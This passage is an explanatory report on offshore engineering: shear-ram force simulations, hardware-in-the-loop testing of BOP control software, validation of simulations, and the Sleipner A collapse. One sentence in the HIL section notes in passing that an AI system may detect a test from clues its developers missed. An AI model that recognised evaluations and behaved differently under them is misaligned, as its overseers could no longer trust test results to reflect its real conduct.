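Tier 1 models only the blades and the pipe, not the fluid. The force rises to 626,200 pounds per ram before the pipe breaks. At that point, the rams have left 12.9 per cent of the space around the pipe open.

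For Tier 2, the team first repeated the structural calculation with the well's pressure squeezing the pipe. They then exported the shape of the rams and the deformed pipe at five positions, calculated a steady flow around each shape, and added the fluid forces to the cutting force. This method accounts for the pipe's effect on the flow but not for any bending of the pipe by the moving oil.

In Tier 3, the structural simulation and the flow calculation affect each other at a few points. The structural simulation pauses, the flow calculation supplies the pressures on the steel, and the structural simulation resumes with those pressures applied until the next pause.

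Tier 4 couples the fluid and structural calculations throughout, updating the fluid forces on the steel at every structural step. A single closure requires between one million and ten million of these updates. On the team's 16-core server, a run at full detail and true speed would have taken an estimated 18.4 years. Moving the rams 16 times faster would still have taken an estimated 1.3 years.

To get a result in about a day, the team had to replace the solid blocks of the pipe with a smaller number of thin shell elements. The solid-block pipe was the only part of the model it had compared with a real test. The simplified pipe failed to break when it should have, and the cutting force rose above 2.1 million pounds. Green and colleagues call the Tier 4 forces "not physically accurate". Although Tier 4 was in principle the most complete method, the simplification made its results the least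 believable.

The forces are easiest to compare where 20 per cent of the space around the pipe is still open, shortly before the peak.

| Tier | Cutting the pipe (pounds per ram) | Static pressure | Moving oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: structure alone | 466,100 | left out | left out | 466,100 |
| 2: flow added afterwards | 494,000 | 311,000 | 278 | 805,300 |
| 3: exchange at set points | 507,000 | 311,000 | 278 | 818,000 |
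| 4: fully coupled, simplified pipe | 636,100 | 311,000 | 70 | 947,000 |

The totals for Tiers 2 and 3 differ by less than 2 per cent, so the team chose the simpler Tier 2 for the rest of its work. Almost all of the fluid's contribution comes from static pressure, and calculating it doesn't require a flow simulation. This force equals the pressure times the cross-sectional area of the rod, so 311,000 pounds at 11,000 psi corresponds to a rod six inches across. The movement of the oil adds 278 pounds, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

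Stopping a moving column of oil also sends a pulse of pressure down the well, like the bang in household pipes when someone shuts a tap quickly. The standard estimate of the pulse is density times the speed of sound times the change in velocity, which comes to about 140 psi here. A separate simulation of the well gave about 165 psi, even for a ram that closed in five seconds. Both figures are small compared with 11,000 psi.

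### What changes the force

The shape of the blades mattered far more than the choice between Tiers 2 and 3. The manufacturers had not initially agreed to share their designs, so the team drew an approximate ram from public images and data sheets and gave it a sharp cutting edge. Three manufacturers later supplied their real designs, which all had blunter edges. The force needed to cut the pipe rose from 626,200 pounds with the approximate ram to between 1.24 and 1.34 million pounds with the real designs.

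The simulation images show why. A sharp blade cuts into the outside of the pipe early on, while a blunt one squeezes the pipe until it suddenly gives way. A team that put all its effort into coupling the oil to the steel, but kept the wrong blade, would have improved its answer by 2 per cent when the answer was off by half.

Comparing the simulation with the old formula would have revealed a possible problem. With the strength of the simulated steel and about 14.8 square inches of pipe wall, the formula gives 1.28 million pounds, almost exactly the result for the first manufacturer's ram. The match is partly luck, since the formula doesn't account for the blade, but if a detailed simulation produces half the force of a rough calculation, the difference needs an explanation.

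The team then changed one condition at a time. Apart from the comparison of designs, all of these runs used the first manufacturer's ram.

| Condition | Values tried | Highest total force (million pounds per ram) |
|---|---|---|
| Ram design | three manufacturers | 1.59, 1.53, 1.55 |
| Closing time | 45, 30, 8 and 5.6 seconds | 1.51, 1.51, 1.56, 1.59 |
| Flow | 30,000, 60,000 and 100,000 barrels a day | 1.59 for all three |
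| Well pressure | 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 11,000 psi | 1.45, 1.45, 1.50, 1.59 |
| Type of oil | the baseline oil and a denser, thicker one | 1.59 for both |
| Pipe diameter and wall | 6⅝ and 0.813 inches; 5⅞ and 0.938; 5½ and 1.125 | 1.59, 1.77, 1.80 |

Pipe size had the largest effect in this group. The total force was 13 per cent higher for the narrowest pipe, which had the thickest wall, than for the widest, which had the thinnest. The amount of steel does not explain the difference, because the 5⅞-inch pipe, judging by its dimensions, has slightly less steel in its cross-section than the 6⅝-inch pipe but took 14 per cent more force to cut. Green and colleagues found no clear relation between force and pipe size in so few cases.

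Some of the small effects in the table result from the team's earlier choices. Closing time has little effect, mainly because C is zero, so the simulated steel does not get stronger when it deforms quickly. The team says that other steels, including other batches of the same grade, might. Flow makes almost no difference, partly because Tier 2 does not include the moving oil's effect on the pipe, so the cutting force is the same 1,281,000 pounds at all three flow rates. Tier 3 included that effect and the result changed little, but the team ran it only with the sharp-edged ram.

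Flow also pushes the rams upwards, along the bore, with a force of up to 52,130 pounds in these runs. This presses them against their guides and adds friction, which the study did not calculate. As a rough estimate, the friction would add about 26,000 pounds, or less than 2 per cent of the closing force, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5, the value the study used for contact between metal parts. The force figures are not enough to determine whether the seals could be damaged.

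### What the ram study leaves out

Green and colleagues simulate a pipe that is centred in the bore and carries no load along its length. They list this as a conservative assumption, but the pipe at Macondo was off-centre and under load. They acknowledge elsewhere that compression can push the pipe to one side and affect the rams, and they recommend studying this. Their study is narrower on this point than MCS Kenny's earlier one, though it describes the steel better.

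The study also simplifies the fluid to oil alone, without gas, sand or rock. In a real blowout, gas can separate from the oil as it rises, and the well may then produce long pockets of gas followed by slugs of liquid that strike the rams. The study leaves out those impacts and erosion by solids. The finding that flow adds little force therefore applies to a steady stream of clean oil around a centred pipe.

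The team checked its structural and flow models separately, so neither comparison tested the two combined. It compared the structural model with MCS Kenny's shear tests, which had no flow, and the flow model with a 1993 experiment on fluid passing a cube in a channel, which had no ram or breaking pipe.

The study calculates the force that the pistons must overcome but leaves out the hydraulics that drive them, so it also doesn't show whether a particular BOP could close. An engineer would still have to work out the area of the pistons and the pressure left in the accumulators near the end of the stroke, when the pipe breaks and the gas has expanded and cooled.

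The team put its results into a database that estimates the force for conditions between the simulated ones. Such an estimate is reasonable for a pressure of 6,000 psi, since the team simulated cases at 5,000 and 7,000 psi. It is less reliable for a well that differs from the baseline in several ways at once, because the team never deliberately varied two conditions together.

BSEE, the regulator, has not adopted the results. The report went online by mistake in May 2017, without a disclaimer. BSEE later added a notice to every page saying that it had released the document only for peer review and that the document does not represent "any agency determination or policy".

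## Testing real control software against simulated equipment

Even a ram strong enough to cut the pipe closes only if the control system sends the right command. In *Testing subsea BOPs to the limit*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore Engineer, Maslin (2014) explains that at depths beyond about 1,200 to 1,500 metres, a pressure signal takes too long to travel down a hydraulic line from the rig. Computers on the rig therefore send electrical or optical signals to controllers on the BOP, which operate its valves. The same controllers can start an emergency disconnect, a programmed sequence that frees the rig from the well.

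A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test checks this kind of software before the equipment goes to sea. Engineers connect the real control computer to a simulation of the equipment it controls, and the two exchange signals in real time.

### The gap in ordinary testing

Much of the early offshore work on HIL testing concerned dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship or floating rig in place by controlling its thrusters. Skjetne and Sørensen (2004), in *Computer-based systems on ships and offshore vessels*, examined incidents that operators had reported to the International Marine Contractors Association. Computers were the primary cause of 19 per cent of major position losses in 2000 and 33 per cent in 2001. The share rose because total losses fell from 36 to 21, while the number caused by computers stayed at about seven. However, the association saw a rising trend in computer-related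 incidents from 1990 onwards.

In 2001, a vessel was passing a pipe to a platform when its active control computer crashed. The crew switched to the backup, which crashed too, and they had to steer clear manually. A second computer protects well against a broken circuit board, but Korn (2013) points out in *In the Loop* that if both run the same software, one defect can disable both. Korn is an engineer at the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and certifies that they comply.

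Ordinary tests were poor at finding such defects. In a factory acceptance test, engineers usually sent the control system a signal and checked its response, but the response did not affect the next signal. The sea trial was often the first test of the complete system in a closed loop, where each command changed the vessel's movement and therefore the next sensor reading. Trials usually took place in calm weather, and engineers could safely cause only a few faults. On one diving vessel, a design error made the thrusters go to full power during a failure, when they should have gone to a safe state.

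Skjetne and Sørensen assumed that sea trials revealed only a small part of the software problems, but they did not measure the share. They prepared their report for Marine Cybernetics, a Norwegian company that had recently developed HIL testing as a commercial service. Oil companies, shipowners and equipment vendors contributed to the report, and the incident records came from outside the company, so the evidence of software problems is stronger than the evidence for HIL testing as the remedy.

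### The steps of a test

Engineers disconnect the control computer, its operator panels and its communication links from the equipment. They replace the sensors and actuators with a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator receives every command, calculates how the equipment would respond and sends back the readings that the real sensors would produce.

Suppose an operator presses the button to close a pipe ram. The control computer sends a pulse to open a directional control valve, but the valve is simulated. The simulator calculates the flow of fluid into the ram's cylinder and sends back a falling supply pressure. In a test of an ordinary function, the engineers check that the right ram closes and that the panel displays its position correctly.

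The testers then repeat the operation with a fault. They might freeze the pressure reading at its last value, so that the panel shows full pressure while the simulated accumulators empty. If the requirements call for an alarm and none sounds, they record a deviation. The vendor corrects the software, and the testers run the same scenario again. The simulator can reproduce it exactly, which would be difficult at sea.

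*Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems* (Skjetne and Egeland, 2006) sets out the method's formal framework. It distinguishes a fault, such as a thruster losing a propeller blade, from the resulting failure mode, in this case a thruster that produces less force than the computer commanded. Many different faults have the same effect on the control system, so testers can work through a manageable list of failure modes instead of every possible fault. The table applies the paper's list of signal failures to a pressure sensor that should read 345 bar.

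| Signal failure | Example of what the control computer receives |
|---|---|
| Scaling error | every reading 10 per cent too low |
| Wild points | an occasional reading of 900 bar |
| Bias | every reading 15 bar too high |
| Drift | an error that grows by 1 bar a minute |
| Noise | readings that jump between 325 and 365 bar |
| Freeze | 345 bar, even after the real pressure falls |
| Signal at its limit | the top of the sensor's range, because a wire has broken |
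| Value out of range | −40 bar |
| Loss of signal | nothing |
| Wrong status flag | a good reading marked as faulty, or the reverse |
| Network failure | late, empty or corrupted messages |

Some of these faults are easy for a control system to catch. Its input electronics can detect a broken wire, and its software can reject a pressure of −40 bar. A slow drift is harder to catch, because each reading looks plausible. The software has to compare the readings with those from other sensors or with its own calculation of the expected pressure.

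With three sensors, the software can use majority voting. If two read 345 bar and the third reads 360, it discards the third. With two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is wrong, so an operator has to give one of them priority. If the preferred sensor is the faulty one, the software discards the good reading. Voting also fails when one fault affects all the sensors. Skjetne and Sørensen give the example of a ship whose separate positioning instruments all take corrections from the same gyrocompass.

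For this reason, Skjetne and Egeland want a test programme to include shared causes of failure, relevant combinations of failures and reconstructions of reported incidents, as well as every operating mode and a large set of single failures. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. For a system with 100 signals, applying each of the 11 failures to each signal would take 1,100 tests, or about 183 hours at ten minutes a test. Applying every combination of two failures to every pair of signals would take more than 11 years of continuous testing. Testers can do little to speed this up, because the real control computer runs at its own speed.

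### Conditions for a trustworthy result

Skjetne and Egeland's definition of a HIL simulator includes their central condition, that the system under test "will not experience any qualitative difference" from being connected to the real equipment. A control computer gets all its information about the sea and the BOP through its inputs, so the condition concerns the kind of signals it receives, their timing and their consistency with each other. A simulator would probably meet the condition even if a simulated pressure were 2 bar too high, but it would fail if it produced an impossible combination of readings that sent the software into an alarm state.

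The simulator's time step and any delay in its connection to the controller should each be less than one tenth of the controller's sampling time, the interval between its successive readings. If a controller reads its sensors ten times a second, each limit is 10 milliseconds. A longer delay would have the same effect as a slow sensor, and the controller might correct too late and overshoot because it is working with old information. A longer time step could miss fast movements or make the calculation unstable.

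Real-time operation also limits how detailed the simulation can be. The fully coupled ram model described earlier needed years to calculate one closure at full detail, so it could not keep up with a real controller. A much simpler model, which leaves out the shape of the torn steel, can supply the believable pressure and ram position that the controller needs at each moment. Skjetne and Egeland allow engineers to replace detailed equations with characteristic curves, or even logical rules, as long as the interaction with the controller stays realistic throughout the expected operating conditions.

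Fault tests can push a simplified model beyond those conditions. A valve model that is accurate between 60 and 345 bar will still produce numbers when a simulated leak reduces the pressure to 5 bar. Skjetne and Egeland therefore want the simulator to report automatically when a sub-model leaves its validity range, though the reliability of that warning depends on how accurately the range is stated.

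The function under test must also be testable, which Skjetne and Egeland define as both controllable and observable. A function is controllable if each of its possible behaviours can be produced by some set of inputs. It is observable if a tester can tell from the outputs what the function did. To test whether a computer can hold a rig in position, for example, the tester must be able to supply measurements of position, heading and wind, and see the resulting thruster commands. If the software stops using a bad sensor but neither the panel nor any command changes, the function is not observable. A dedicated test interface can solve this by giving the tester access to more of the software's internal state.

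*Offshore Engineer* says the control system "cannot sense any difference" between the simulator and the real world, which is the central condition for the test, but Korn describes complications in the wiring. A large control system may collect its signals through cabinets spread across the ship, so testers often connect the simulator to the communication network or a special test port instead of the original cables. The system's self-checks may then detect that the usual circuits are open and raise large numbers of alarms, which the testers have to manage. If testers use a special port, the control system also needs a switch that makes it take its inputs from that port.

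In both arrangements, part of the software is in a state it would not be in at sea. Engineers can see the alarms and judge whether they affect the result, whereas an AI system may detect a test from clues its developers have not noticed.

### From three rigs to a blowout preventer

In 2009, Maersk Drilling tried HIL testing on the dynamic positioning system of a new floating rig, the *Maersk Developer*. *HIL merges risk-free testing, virtual drilling* (Mazerov, 2011) reports that the trial found failures, which persuaded Maersk to continue. Marine Cybernetics went on to test power management for the *Developer* and two sister rigs, including its connection to the positioning system, and then tested the drilling controls made by National Oilwell Varco.

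The positioning simulator included wind, current, the rig's motion, thrusters and sensors. For power management, the engineers simulated generators, circuit breakers and electric drives. Marine Cybernetics typically spent about three months building a model, then three to five weeks testing the controls against it. The vendor then corrected its software, and the testers checked the corrections in a final round. National Oilwell Varco had already tested its own software in a similar way, but one of its directors said the outside test "provided us with a better product in the end". The company had little reason to exaggerate what its own tests missed, although the comment appeared in an article that also promoted its cooperation with Marine Cybernetics.

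The BOP project came a few years later, when Samsung Heavy Industries was building four drillships for Maersk Drilling, with BOPs from GE Oil & Gas. Marine Cybernetics tested the first BOP's control system before the BOP went aboard the *Maersk Viking*. The parties signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Marine Cybernetics gave GE a list of the documents it needed. It also held a workshop with Maersk to decide which areas deserved the most attention.

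One team used GE's piping diagrams, electrical schematics, arrangement drawings and lists of input and output signals to build the simulators in Matlab and Simulink, which are common engineering software. The simulators could run on standard laptops. Another team prepared the connections to the control system. Commissioning the full setup took five days. By the end, the engineers could operate every function from the BOP's controls and check the simulators' responses.

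The first phase of testing took another ten days. Most tests were failure tests, which simulated bad sensor and command signals, mechanical failures, and loss of power or communication in various operating modes. The rest checked the system against its functional description and operating manuals. All the parties had agreed on the programme in advance, and the testers repeated a test if its result was unclear or anyone wanted confirmation.

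Building the simulator from the vendor's documents made it possible to test before installation, but the test could miss errors in those documents. If a drawing showed a valve opening at 60 bar when the real valve needed 80, the control software and the simulator could both follow the drawing and show no mismatch. As Offshore Engineer describes it, the five days of commissioning established that the simulator and the controls worked together. Finding an error in the drawing would have required measurements from the real valve.

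By March 2014 Marine Cybernetics had contracts to test ten BOPs and had completed four. The tests appealed to Samsung because it no longer had to rely entirely on the supplier's word. Dillip Moharana, a senior manager at the shipyard, said that without such a test "we have to believe the vendor".

### Testing without the source code

Marine Cybernetics did not need the vendors' source code because HIL testing is a black-box method. The tester controls the inputs, observes the outputs and compares them with the requirements. For example, if the backup controller is required to take over when the main one loses power, the tester can cut the main controller's power and see whether the backup takes over.

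DNV, which now carries on Marine Cybernetics' work, describes its current practice in *HIL testing*. It treats the control system as a black box, but considers a functional description and detailed knowledge of the system's signals and equipment essential for deciding what to test. For ships' systems, a test takes about five days, either in DNV's laboratory or at the vendor's office, according to DNV's *HIL Testing for Marine Systems*.

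An outside tester can also bring together products from competitors who would not show each other their code. In 2011 Marine Cybernetics estimated that a typical drilling vessel had more than 3,000 software-driven components that had to communicate. DNV's *HIL testing* describes integration tests in which engineers connect the real control systems to each other and simulate only the remaining signals. These tests can expose mismatched units. If one system sends a pressure of 345 bar and another reads the number as pounds per square inch, the second will act as though the pressure were only about 24 bar.

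A black-box test can show that a system misbehaves, but not which line of code is responsible. It also reveals nothing about code that no test runs. Korn describes a ship whose crew could not transfer propulsion control to the bridge before leaving port. Two neighbouring buttons selected different control positions, and their contacts had closed at the same time. Nothing looked wrong from the outside, and the control system could not identify the error. A tester could have found the problem without seeing any code, but only by trying two selections together that were supposed to be mutually exclusive. Korn argues, with the benefit of hindsight, that a test programme prepared under the American Bureau of Shipping's guide would have included that case.

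A tester's independence also has limits. Marine Cybernetics' chief technology officer, Øyvind Smogeli, told Mazerov that the company had "no vested interest in the outcome" because it neither made nor repaired the systems it tested. That gives it less reason than a vendor to overlook a fault, but it still has an interest in showing that HIL testing is worth buying. DNV sells the tests and, as a classification society, has written certification rules that focus on them.

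### Faults found and faults missed

The largest published count of issues comes from DNV itself. Its *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems* reports more than 14,000 issues in more than 500 control systems, or about 28 per system. Another DNV page, *Control Systems and Cybernetics Advisory*, reports about 1,000 machines and systems tested since 2002 but doesn't give the number of issues found in them.

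Most of these issues were probably not dangerous. John Pedersen, Maersk Drilling's lead engineer, estimated that two to three per cent of the failures found had to be corrected for safety reasons, though he warned that the numbers were hard to calculate. If that percentage applied to DNV's total, there would be 280 to 420 safety-critical faults, or roughly one for every one or two systems. This figure is rough because it combines one customer's estimate with the tester's count across many kinds of equipment. Even so, one such fault in every second system would justify a few weeks of testing on a drilling rig.

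None of these figures gives the proportion of faults that the tests catch. Measuring that would require counting the software faults that appeared after the tested systems entered service. Other favourable assessments also come from participants. Vik, Godhavn and colleagues (2014), in *Independent HIL testing brings systematic, effective verification of MPD systems*, found the method effective for managed pressure drilling, in which a control system regulates the pressure in the well. They worked for Marine Cybernetics, the oil company Statoil and AGR Enhanced Drilling.

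Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem make the most useful outside criticism in *Deriving Verification Objectives and Scenarios for Maritime Systems*. They argue that ship testing concentrates too much on single component failures, because accidents can also result from interactions among people, software and machinery even when every component works as designed. They add that a vessel may pass a test because circumstances were favourable, and that a small change in its condition could change the result.

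Rokseth and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology propose starting from the accident engineers want to prevent. The engineers then ask how each command could contribute to it, whether by being absent, wrong, too early or too late, or by lasting too long or stopping too soon. On a BOP, for example, a disconnect command could be correct in itself but come before the shear ram has cut the pipe. No component would have failed, so a list of component failures might not include this case. The researchers intend their method to supply better scenarios for HIL tests and sea trials, not to replace those tests and trials.

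Korn, whose employer also promotes HIL testing, calls it a mistake to believe that any test programme can identify every defect. Laboratories often use hardware that is nominally identical to the installed equipment, but engineers do not fully understand how much the remaining differences matter. A later software change can also undo the value of an earlier test. Maersk kept its HIL laboratory intact after the 2009 project so that it could test future versions.

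US government records show that much of a BOP's reliability depends on equipment other than its control software. SafeOCS's *2023 WCE Annual Report* covers 5,130 failures in subsea well control equipment that companies reported from 2017 to 2023. Crews found almost 90 per cent of them during maintenance, inspection and testing. Valves, pressure regulators, piping and accumulators failed most often, and a HIL simulator replaces all of these with models. A HIL test can therefore show how the software would respond to a leaking regulator, but not whether the regulator on a particular rig will leak.

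Control panels and subsea electronics, the kind of hardware that HIL tests keep in the loop, also failed more often than expected for their number. These failures may come from software defects or from components worn out after years at sea, and a short test of a new unit is much better at finding software defects. The totals combine all reporting rigs, so they cannot show whether rigs with HIL-tested controls had fewer failures.

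## Checking a simulation against measurements

A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces valves, pumps and accumulators with models, so its result is only as reliable as those models. Engineers check a model by measuring the real equipment, but they often cannot measure it in the conditions they most want to know about, such as a violent storm over 3,000 metres of water. They can still compare the simulation with a test they can run, work out how much the comparison proves, and decide how far beyond that test's conditions to trust the simulation.

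### Error and uncertainty

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard method, V&V 20, for checking simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. Coleman chaired the committee that wrote it, and his paper *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the method to a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s, which involved experiments on models in three towing tanks.

The method starts with the comparison error, E, which is the simulated result, S, minus the measured result, D:

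E = S − D

A small E does not prove that the physics in the model is right. The computer solves the equations in finite steps, which introduces numerical error. The inputs, such as the stiffness of a hose, may be slightly wrong, and so may the measurement. Any of these errors could hide a mistake in the physics or make a sound model look faulty. Engineers therefore estimate a standard uncertainty for each one, roughly its typical size, and combine the three:

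u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The formula squares the uncertainties before adding them because independent errors partly cancel, so the total is smaller than a plain sum. The model error, which comes from wrong or missing physics, probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. If E is much larger than u_val, nearly all of E is model error. If E is smaller than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and the comparison cannot estimate it more precisely.

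ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) uses the example of a 200-gram ball launched at 50 metres a second and an angle of 45 degrees. The simulation includes gravity and air drag but not wind or spin.

| Source of uncertainty | How ASME estimated it | Size (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | ran the simulation with shorter and shorter time steps and extrapolated to zero | 2.78 |
| Inputs | ran it 10,000 times with random variations in air density, drag, speed and angle | 5.89 |
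| Measurement | took the spread of ten launches | 2.01 |

The simulated ball travels 86.61 metres on average and the real one 80.26, so the difference, E, is 6.35 metres. The combined uncertainty is √(2.78² + 5.89² + 2.01²), or 6.82 metres, which puts the model error between −0.47 and 13.17 metres. The measurements are therefore consistent both with a model with no error and with one that overshoots by 13 metres.

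A simulation with poor input data is hard to prove wrong. If the engineers had known the drag even less precisely, u_val would have been larger and the same 6.35-metre error would have looked more acceptable. They must also compare the result with what the decision requires. ASME supposes that the prediction must be within 7 metres. Adding E and u_val gives about 13 metres, so the model fails this requirement even though E is smaller than u_val.

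ASME's remedy is to measure the drag better and shorten the time steps, which should reduce the input uncertainty to less than 3 metres and the numerical uncertainty to less than 1 metre. At those limits, u_val would be about 3.7 metres. If E stayed at 6.35 metres, the model error would lie between about 2.6 and 10.1 metres. The engineers would then have good reason to think the model overshoots, and could look for missing physics such as spin.

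The comparison is also weaker if the engineers have already used the same measurements to adjust the model, as the shear-ram team did when it chose a constant for its steel. This adjustment is called calibration, and an independent check afterwards needs different measurements.

Coleman limits the standard to the conditions of the experiment, which he calls the validation point. Engineers need a further argument to extend the experiment's results to conditions they cannot reproduce.

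### A mooring too deep for the tank

Designers of floating platforms have had to make such an argument. The mooring lines that hold a platform in place and the risers, the pipes that connect it to the seabed, both affect how the platform moves in a storm. The designers would like to test a scale model of the whole system in a wave basin, but at one-sixtieth scale, 3,000 metres of water would require a basin 50 metres deep. A much smaller model would fit, but the drag on very thin lines does not shrink in proportion.

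*Model-the-Model*, from the Offshore Technology Research Center in Texas, describes an alternative that the centre studied for DeepStar, an oil industry research consortium, in a project completed in 2003. Engineers first simulate the platform and use the simulation to design a shortened mooring that fits in the basin. They then build a scale model of the hull and deck, attach the shortened lines, and measure how the model responds to wind, waves and current.

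Next, they simulate the scale model, including its short lines, and adjust the simulation until it agrees with the basin measurements. This step gives the method its name. Once the simulation agrees, they put in the full-length lines and full-scale drag and damping values, and predict how the real platform will move. If the prediction is close to what the designers expected, it supports the design.

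The basin test is a strong check on the hull because it measures wave forces directly and can reveal effects the simulation left out, such as waves slamming into the deck. It is a much weaker check on the mooring lines. The engineers change the lines' length and drag after the test, so the full-depth prediction depends on values that were not tested in the basin.

According to a Hart Energy article about research by DNV and two British universities, engineers usually design a shortened mooring to match the static behaviour of the full mooring, meaning how hard the lines pull back when the platform moves a given distance. The resulting tests give poor data on how the lines behave in motion, including their rapidly changing tension and their damping. Damping occurs because drag takes energy out of the motion as the lines sweep sideways through the water with the platform's movement.

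Researchers at Strathclyde University found that lines that hang in a curve lose most of this energy close to the seabed, in the part that does not fit in the basin. When they doubled the drag coefficient of the lines in a simulation of a moored production ship in a hurricane, the ship moved about 40 per cent less, but the total tension rose by up to 20 per cent. A designer therefore cannot be cautious simply by choosing a high drag value, which would give a safe estimate of the tension but make the ship look steadier than it is.

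The research centre's summary of the DeepStar study gives no accuracy figures; those are in the project's final report. Hart Energy describes the results of DeepStar and a related project, Verideep, only in general terms. The work showed that shortened moorings were equivalent to full ones for some systems, such as platforms on tight, straight lines. It did not settle when a basin test is worthwhile, which kind of shortening suits which platform, or how to handle the uncertainty of a two-step process. The last gap is serious because engineers can calculate a range for the model error in the basin but have no agreed way to calculate how much wider it becomes at full depth.

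Cambridge University researchers tried to improve the shortened mooring. They kept the upper part of each line in full detail and replaced the rest with a spring and a damper, which technicians can also build in a basin. In a simulated storm, a platform on these lines moved like the full-depth version, with matching line tensions. The usual shortened mooring reproduced the lines' motion poorly in the same storm. The researchers compared one simulation with another, so their result doesn't show whether the full-depth model itself is accurate.

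### Matching the checks to the decision

Some doubt about a simulation's predictions always remains, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Under DNV's recommended practice for this, *Assurance of simulation models* (DNV-RP-0513, 2021), engineers first assess the risk of using a model for a particular purpose, and that risk determines how much confidence they need in it.

DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* describes that risk as the chance that the model is "fooling the user". It gives the required confidence as a level from 0 to 4.

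| Uncertainty about whether the model represents reality | Minor consequences | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | not trusted |

Suppose engineers have medium uncertainty about a simulation of an emergency shutdown. If they use it to choose between two safe hoses, a mistake might have minor consequences, and level 1 would be enough. If they use it to show that a well will close in time, the consequences could be severe, and the same simulation would need level 3. Uncertainty rises if the model is complex, the design is new or the input data are poor.

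The level then determines the checks. Engineers compare this level with the maturity of the model's supplier, since a careful one is less likely to have made undetected mistakes. They also review the model's assumptions, then verify and validate the model. The specification has to state the valid range of inputs and how the model will flag inputs outside it.

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how their models work. Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues at DNV argue in *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime* (2025) that most checks should therefore focus on what a model does, as hardware-in-the-loop testers do with control software. They add that, for critical functions, an independent third party might have to assess the supplier in detail.

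The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) also starts from the consequences of a mistake, but combines them with a different factor. DNV considers how uncertain the model is, while ABS's *Guidance Notes On Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) considers how much the decision depends on it. The sample formula is:

influence = 2 × R + 2 − I

R is 0 if the model only provides information, 1 if it recommends a decision to a person, and 2 if it makes the decision by itself. I is 0 if there is no other evidence, 1 if there is some, and 2 if there is plenty. ABS treats a score of 0 or 1 as low influence, 2 or 3 as moderate, and 4 or more as high.

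A simulation that recommends a mooring design with no other evidence scores 4 for influence. Data from a basin test would lower the score to 3 (moderate). But if a failure could immediately endanger people, ABS still puts the simulation in its most critical category and strongly encourages rigorous checking. A model that acts by itself scores at least 4, regardless of other evidence.

ABS recommends that engineers validate a model, where possible, under the conditions in which they will use it. If the evidence falls short, the person responsible can still accept the model with limits on its use. For example, a mooring simulation that performed well for tight lines but not for slack ones could be accepted for tight lines only. The DNV and ABS documents are both guidance, and both depend on someone rating the risk honestly.

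For subsea control systems, Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, requires third-party verification of the tools that engineers use for hydraulic, electrical and optical analysis. Offshore Technology's *SimulationX Subsea Library is now verified!*, a supplier's announcement, reports that a Swedish institute verified the hydraulic library of SimulationX, the package behind the 159-second shutdown described earlier. It says the library passed "with top marks" but gives no figures, and only customers with a maintenance agreement can get a synopsis of the institute's report.

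Verifying a tool is useful because one fault could affect the many projects that share it. But a sound tool can still give a wrong answer if an engineer describes the equipment badly or divides it into segments that are too coarse. The offshore industry's most expensive example involved a widely used structural program.

### The loss of Sleipner A

The Sleipner A gas platform was to stand in the North Sea on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. Norwegian Contractors built the base for Statoil in a fjord near Stavanger. By 23 August 1991, the crew had lowered it almost completely under water for tests before the deck went on. At 5.49 that morning there was a loud bang, and water poured into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. All 22 people on board got off unhurt. The base sank about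 18 minutes later and broke into rubble.

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells with small triangular gaps, called tricells, where the cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its pressure, and one wall broke. The designers could not have made every wall much thicker, because the base had to float.

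They had calculated the forces with a finite element analysis that divided the structure into 23,000 elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil cites design errors in Sleipner structure loss* (1991) reports the main finding of Statoil's investigation, that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53 per cent of the correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one part of a wall past the next. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports the same result as a 47 per cent underestimate, so the true forces were almost 1.9 times the calculated ones.

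A calculation on paper would have exposed this error. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis for an association of simulation engineers, treats the wall as a beam with water pressing evenly along it. The two ends share the load equally, so:

shear force at each end = pressure × span ÷ 2

The force at each end of the wall can be calculated by hand, without knowing how stiff the concrete is. The re-analysis simplifies the real geometry and uses a wall that spans 5 metres. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 650,000 newtons per square metre, so each end carries about 1.6 million newtons for every metre of the wall's height. A computer result of 53 per cent of that force would have been less than 0.9 million newtons, so an engineer who compared the two numbers would have known that something was wrong.

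A second check was to repeat the computer analysis with smaller elements, as ASME did with the time steps for its ball. NAFEMS did this for a simplified tricell, using a common method to calculate the shear force from the computed stresses. With large elements, the force on one side of the joint came out in the wrong direction. With the smallest, the answers still differed by about a fifth of the true value, depending on where the engineer read the stresses. Results that keep changing as the elements shrink have a large numerical uncertainty, and a designer should not rely on them.

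Both checks are forms of verification. They would have shown that the computer had solved its equations badly, but they might not have saved the platform, because the designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. Collins and colleagues report that the wall broke under an estimated 65 metres of water. It was required to withstand 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed before 105 metres. The strength formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at 120 metres. An engineer who used that formula with the correct shear force might therefore still have approved the wall.

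Statoil's investigators similarly found that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis and the steel reinforcement had the wrong layout. According to Collins and colleagues, the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the steel ties through it had extended higher, or if certain bars had been about half a metre longer. It would then have failed at about 85 metres, which was enough to survive that day but well short of 105 metres.

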